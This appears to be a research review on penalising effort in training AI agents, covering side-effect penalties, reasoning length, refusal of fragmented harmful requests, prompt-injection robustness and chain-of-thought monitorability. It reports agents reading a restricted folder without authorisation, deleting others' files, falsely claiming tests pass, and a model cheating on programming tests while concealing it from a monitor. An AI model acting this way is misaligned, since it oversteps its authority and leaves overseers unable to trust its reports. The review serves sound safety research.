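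The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 0.4 to 9.2 percentage points higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four kinds of task. One task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 model calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed 71.5% of the tests and the simpler agent passed 63.7%.

Both agents had the same call limit. The simpler agent used about 18% of it, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used at least 89%, about five times as many calls, and scored 7.8 points higher. Whether the simpler agent stopped too soon depends on how much those points are worth to the user, and neither agent had a set value for weighing points against calls.

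More calls don't explain the whole difference. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls when its limit rose from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's score rose from 56.6% to 67.2%. At the lower limit, its planning used calls that the task needed, which is consistent with the regress objection.

The separate controller sometimes judged the work much better than the workers did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers took pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect. The workers' own confidence ranked the correct proof higher in 55% of pairs, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdict ranked it higher in 88%. Better judgement of this kind would help an agent decide when to stop and which final answer to choose.

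### How far the training carries over

Three of these studies tested what they had trained under new conditions:

| Study | What changed after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Sabbata and colleagues | New questions from many academic subjects | 28% to 36% fewer tokens than STaR; accuracy up 2.5 points for the smaller model, down 3.8 for the larger |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five problems per paper instead of three, hard ones early, 1,024 tokens | 35.4% of the points, compared with 12.6% untrained |
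| Wen and colleagues | A different model, Qwen3-14B | 53.7% fewer tokens; accuracy up from 71.0% to 74.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | A larger DeepSeek-R1 version, with 32 billion parameters | 45.6% fewer tokens; accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% instead of 62.3% |

MetaCtrl's transfer is the most useful of these results because a developer could train one controller and use it with several models. The larger model's loss of accuracy in the first row is close to the margin of error, but it suggests that a model's tendency to write less can carry over to new questions more easily than its ability to judge when to write less.

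All of these tests used questions with known answers, where a misjudgement could produce a wrong answer or waste tokens but could not damage anyone's files. Paglieri and colleagues did train an agent to act, but they tested it in the game it was trained in.

### Including side effects in the price

A reward based on correct answers and token prices doesn't count losses to other people. One way to include them is attainable-utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on the power-seeking theorems, proposed with two colleagues in 2019. It penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve afterwards:

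reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal from then on. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, which the original method also rescales.

Suppose one of these other goals is to connect to the project's database. Deleting .env.old would reduce the agent's ability to do so from 1 to 0. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for tidying up the file and λ is 5, the total is 1 − 5 = −4, so it should leave the file alone. Deleting scratch.tmp carries no penalty because it doesn't affect the agent's ability to achieve any of the other goals.

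The formula also penalises gains in ability, because it counts changes in either direction. If renting five servers raised the agent's ability to run large computations from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty would be 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. This would discourage an agent from acquiring resources that the task doesn't need.

The penalty works only if the agent's estimates are right. An agent that mistakes .env.old for junk will predict that deleting it changes nothing, and will delete it. The penalty also measures changes in what the agent can do, which only roughly match what other people could lose. Publishing a colleague's private letters, for example, could harm the colleague but would barely affect the agent's abilities. The method was designed for small simulated worlds where an agent can learn each Qᵢ by practice. Estimating these values for every command in a real company's systems would be much harder.

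#### Tasks whose right answer is to do nothing

Developers could also change the training tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding agents edit programs needlessly because nearly all their training tasks require a change. Under the VOC formula, checking whether a change is needed has no value if every task requires one, because the result can't affect the agent's choice. Any penalty on token use would then train the agent to skip the check.

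Suppose instead that the bug is already fixed in 20% of the tasks, where the only correct response is to leave the program alone. An agent that always edits is right 80% of the time, while one that checks first can be right every time. The check is now worth 0.2, so training favors it.

Training an agent to ask permission would work the same way, with a simulated user who answers questions. Each question would need a penalty, or the agent would learn to ask about everything. Zhao and colleagues' training is similar, since their model learned to skip problems it could not solve. But their model learned to hold back to save tokens, and an agent also has to hold back when acting would take few tokens.

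### Thinking harder when other people are affected

Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should spend more thought on a decision when more is at stake for the people involved. Their starting point is contractualism, the view that the right action is one that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of thought, so the system should often follow a simple rule instead. It chooses the method m that maximises:

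E[ Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m) ]

Each Δu is what one of the N affected people gains from the outcome, and C(m) is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours outcomes that benefit everyone. For two people, gains of 3 and 3 give 9, gains of 5 and 1 give 5, and gains of 10 and 0 give 0. The formula has to exclude outcomes that leave people worse off, because two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

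Levine and colleagues tested the idea without training any models. They gave 240 short cases about AI agents to four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. In one prompt, they told the model to apply obvious rules, and in another to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. In a third, they told it to simulate a negotiation only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule. In a fourth, they asked for an answer without explicit reasoning.

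All four prompts got almost all of the 120 easy cases right. On the 120 hard ones, rules did poorly, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but used the most tokens. The prompt that let the model choose fell between the two in accuracy and token use. With that prompt, the model mostly used rules in easy cases and used negotiation more often in hard ones, so models can vary their effort in roughly the intended way when told how.

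The experiment is much weaker as evidence that more thought protects other people. In every hard case, the answer marked correct was to break a rule. In one case, from the appendix to the 2025 version, an AI assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted folder to win a $1 million grant. The colleague is unreachable, and a mistake in the folder's permissions lets the assistant read the file. The answer marked correct is to read it. Qu and colleagues count that kind of unauthorised read as overstepping.

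A model that approved every violation would get full marks on the hard cases, because none of them required it to think carefully and then keep to the rule. The researchers also defined the correct answers as those an ideal negotiation would reach, which favors the prompt that simulates one. And the models could answer only yes or no, although waiting for the colleague or asking someone else with authority would often be the sensible choice.

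Imagined consent is also a poor substitute for real consent when the agent wants the result. A developer could use the same idea more cautiously by letting the agent think further to reject an action that the rules allow, but never to approve one that they forbid. The agent would miss some chances to help, including the grant, but an error in the imagined negotiation couldn't widen its authority.

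### What each reward would select

Suppose an agent trains on thousands of tasks in which it may remove an old-looking file. Removing the file is worth 1 to the user. In 2% of cases, the file is somebody else's only copy, and deleting it is a loss of 200 to that person. Each token the agent uses counts as a loss of 0.0001.

The agent tries four behaviours. It can delete the file at once, using 200 tokens. It can investigate for 2,000 tokens, which catches nine in ten of the dangerous files, and delete the file if it seems safe. It can ask the user, which takes 300 tokens and user attention worth 0.1, and always gets the right answer. Or it can leave the file alone, using 50 tokens.

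| Behaviour | Average reward with a token price alone | Average reward when all losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.98 | −3.02 |
| Investigate, then decide | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Ask the user | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Leave the file alone | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Training selects the agent that deletes at once if the reward subtracts only a token penalty, and the agent that asks if the reward counts everyone's losses. Removing the token penalty would not fix the first reward. Deleting at once would then score 1, while investigating and asking would each score 0.98, because they sometimes leave a file in place out of caution and the reward counts this as a failure to finish the task.

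Designers can use the better reward only if someone knows about the other person's loss during training. In a simulated folder, the designer can mark the dangerous files in advance, but records of real work may never show the loss. Training can also miss rare losses. If only one file in 20,000 is dangerous, a set of 1,000 practice tasks has about a 5% chance of containing one. Designers would have to include such files more often than they occur in real life, then give those tasks less weight in training so that the agent doesn't learn to ask about every file.

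## What penalising effort can damage

An effort penalty discourages any work that doesn't raise the reward, and some of that work protects people. A model may need tokens to detect a dangerous request, and people who monitor agents often rely on the reasoning that the penalty shortens.

### Recognising harm takes effort

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues split each harmful request into two to four fragments and scattered them through the text of a book. The final instruction only asked the model to describe the procedure that the fragments together described. To refuse, the model had to piece the request together and recognise it as harmful.

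The 15 models avoided carrying out the request 95% of the time when a 64,000-token document contained it whole, but only 40% to 45% of the time when it was split into fragments. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed harmless requests of the same kind almost every time, so at least for that model, the drop wasn't caused by difficulty piecing the fragments together.

Higher effort helped a great deal. In the 64,000-token documents, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. For GPT-oss-20b, Fu and colleagues also used the model's reasoning to classify its failures in 16,000-token documents:

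| Effort | Safe response | Failed to recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The score covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. One safety-trained version of a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to 82% of the fragmented requests, up from 34%, but it also refused 41% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%.

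More computation can also help models resist attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks such as instructions planted in a web page. As the models reasoned for longer, many of the attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never. Longer reasoning helped when the rule was clear, but when it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, attackers kept finding loopholes. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000, but larger budgets barely changed how often models refused openly harmful requests.

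Other results seem to point the opposite way. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and 53 simulated tools. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27.2% of the tasks, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related non-reasoning model, refused 74.4%. But the two models were trained differently, and Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the Thinking model's safety. The comparison therefore can't show how more reasoning would affect a single model.

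Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, made a fairer comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same models. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of decisions to refuse or comply stayed the same. With reasoning on, three of the four models became more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, and the fourth became more willing to refuse both. The model's internal state at the first reasoning token already predicted the final decision fairly well.

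The tests differ in how much the model had to work out. Fu and colleagues' models could detect the harm only after combining the fragments. Ri and colleagues' models had largely decided before writing any reasoning, so further thought rarely changed the decision. The models' earlier training may matter too, since *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improves robustness most in models that are already robust. An agent tidying a folder faces a problem like the one in Fu and colleagues' test, because nothing in the request is harmful and the agent has to work out that deleting .env.old would cause harm.

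These experiments changed how much a model reasoned, whereas a penalty in training changes the model itself. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose reasoning had been shortened with the original models. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with L1 to reason to a stated length refused 58.8% of 400 harmful requests, while the original refused 68.8%. It also completed more harmful agent tasks (61.7% instead of 55.5%), though with 176 tasks that difference could be chance. On two smaller models, L1 lowered refusals by less than two percentage points. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's safety, so a proper control would be a model given the same training without the length term.

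### Shorter reasoning can hide more

A model's written reasoning is its working memory, so on a hard problem it usually has to write down steps that a monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) divides the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring into legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. A length penalty mainly threatens coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the output.

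Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters using three kinds of length pressure: a hard cut-off, stated target lengths, as in L1, and a bonus for attempts shorter than others at the same problem.

To measure monitorability, they used a method that OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. They added a possible influence to a prompt, such as a sentence saying that most colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. A second model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the addition had affected the answer.

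The trained models remained mostly monitorable. When the added information was about the user's views, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. With the medical hints, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1's shortest setting, 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Sometimes the reasoning left out the hint, and sometimes it mentioned the hint only as agreeing with a medical argument, so nothing in it showed the monitor that the hint had decided the answer.

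Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning helps another model predict answers to related questions:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third of the possible improvement. Training lowered this gain in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the models became less consistent. For example, one model originally based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on blood glucose. After training, it still named glucose as the main factor but predicted diabetes in a quarter of its answers about patients with normal glucose. The reasoning looked as informative as before but was less useful for predicting the model's answers.

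The write-up *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* reports the opposite effect on a related measure. The researchers trained models with a length penalty on correct answers only, then gave them questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Models trained with a stronger penalty more often admitted that the hint had decided their answer, even in responses of equal length. This is compatible with the diabetes result, because a model can admit an influence on one answer and still be hard to predict on the next.

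Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better monitoring either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses in training may reduce monitorability even when performance improves. If outsiders can read the reasoning, each extra token is also another chance to leak a secret. At a 1-in-10,000 risk per token, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

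The length of a model's reasoning may also affect how easily the model can disguise it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The highest score among frontier models was 15.4%, and models did worse the longer they reasoned. Shorter reasoning might therefore be easier for a model to manipulate, but writing in lowercase is only a rough stand-in for hiding a bad intention.

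### Saving effort in the wrong place

A penalty applies only to what the developer counts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and others in which a penalty on the number of words led models to reason in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

An agent can also move its work from reasoning into tool calls. Sun and colleagues saw some agents make more calls when users turned off the agents' reasoning, although this was a change of setting, not of training. Training can produce far more extreme results when an agent is rewarded for making the right calls and not penalised for extra ones. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent trained this way made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough, and in 97% of runs it reached its call limit without answering. When the researchers changed the reward to penalise unnecessary calls, the agent came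 within 0.1 calls of the right number.

A fixed penalty can also make a model do too little on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied a fixed penalty to each reasoning step of a small model. On an easier mathematics test, responses became 51% shorter and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. On a harder one, responses became 59% shorter and accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.2%. An adaptive penalty shortened responses less but raised accuracy on the harder test to 34.0%.

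Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers can teach a model to take shortcuts. In *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a model had to count the spelling mistakes in a long text. It originally checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it sometimes judged whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. In another task, the model had to return a complete piece of code with one change but often left out the unchanged code at the end. The omission wasn't apparent from its reasoning. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed a change, the model included that part, so it was skipping copying rather than essential work.

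An agent might also claim to have run a check that it skipped. If a grader reads only the agent's final message, "All tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not the agent ran the tests, so any penalty on effort favours skipping them and making the claim anyway. A grader that compares the message with the harness's log would remove this advantage.

Agents do make false or unsupported claims about their work, but the evidence doesn't link these claims to effort penalties. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. These cases can't show how often false claims occur, because users don't challenge all of them. Chen and colleagues tested blocked coding agents and found unsupported claims of verification in 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of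 510 under another, although an AI assistant made those judgements. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. To test the link, researchers would have to train two copies of an agent, one with an effort penalty and one without, and compare each copy's claims with its logs.

### Equal difficulty, unequal stakes

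A uniform penalty on effort can be right on average but wrong for every task. Suppose an agent has two equally difficult repairs to make, each with a 16% chance of a mistake. Each check halves that chance and uses resources worth 0.03 points. A mistake loses 1 point in the first repair and 15 points in the second.

If the training reward is 1 for every correct repair, the penalty per check should be 0.03 for the first repair and 0.03 / 15, or 0.002, for the second, an average of 0.016.

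| | Low-stakes repair | High-stakes repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checks worth running | 2 | 6 |
| Checks the agent runs at a uniform penalty of 0.016 | 3 | 3 |
| Net loss from running the wrong number | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the three missing checks on the high-stakes repair. Some training methods adjust the token budget to a problem's difficulty, but that wouldn't help here because the repairs are equally difficult.

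### Repairs

Developers have tried several ways to delay or restrict the penalty. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) applies it only once the model's accuracy is steadily improving, and only to responses much longer than the shortest correct one. On logic problems, this shortened responses by 40% while performance rose by 14 points. *Correct, Concise and Complete* penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer, which shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28% and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points.

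The second method discourages agents from verifying their answers, because a check that confirms a correct answer always comes after that answer and is therefore penalised. The agent can't identify correct answers in advance, so if it learns to skip the check, it will also skip it when the answer is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues tried to protect safety while shortening reasoning by including trustworthiness in the training objective. Their method made reasoning 19.3% shorter. With their method, Qwen3-8B's refusals fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 under L1, and two other models' refusals rose.

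Developers can also repair the reasoning afterwards. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty on correct answers only. Its score for legibility and coverage, which another model judged on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.794 to 3.480. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict:

reward = [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, zₖ))] / length of o

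Here x is the question, z the reasoning and o the output that followed it. The average covers all the reasoning chains zₖ that the model wrote for that question. If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning but 0.4 on average across the chains, the reward is positive, because the reasoning contains specific information about what the model will do. Training with this reward recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

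The same approach helped a monitor catch a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. The monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. When Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for writing more, its reasoning became equally long but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, so the content of the reasoning evidently mattered more than its length.

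None of these experiments waived the penalty for checks or requests for permission, or varied it with the stakes. Waiving it completely looks risky, given how the chemistry agent behaved when extra calls carried no penalty. It would be safer to reduce the penalty, or to waive it for a limited number of checks before an action that the agent can't undo.

A penalty on effort that depends on the stakes would correct the error in the two repairs, but somebody has to estimate the stakes. If the agent estimates them, it may learn to call every task unimportant to skip checks, or important to get a larger budget. The harness could instead set the penalty by type of action, so that checking before deleting a file is penalised less than checking before listing a folder. This rule is crude because it treats deleting scratch.tmp and deleting .env.old alike. Researchers could test it by training agents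 on pairs of equally difficult tasks with different stakes, then counting the checks they make before irreversible actions in tasks they haven't seen.
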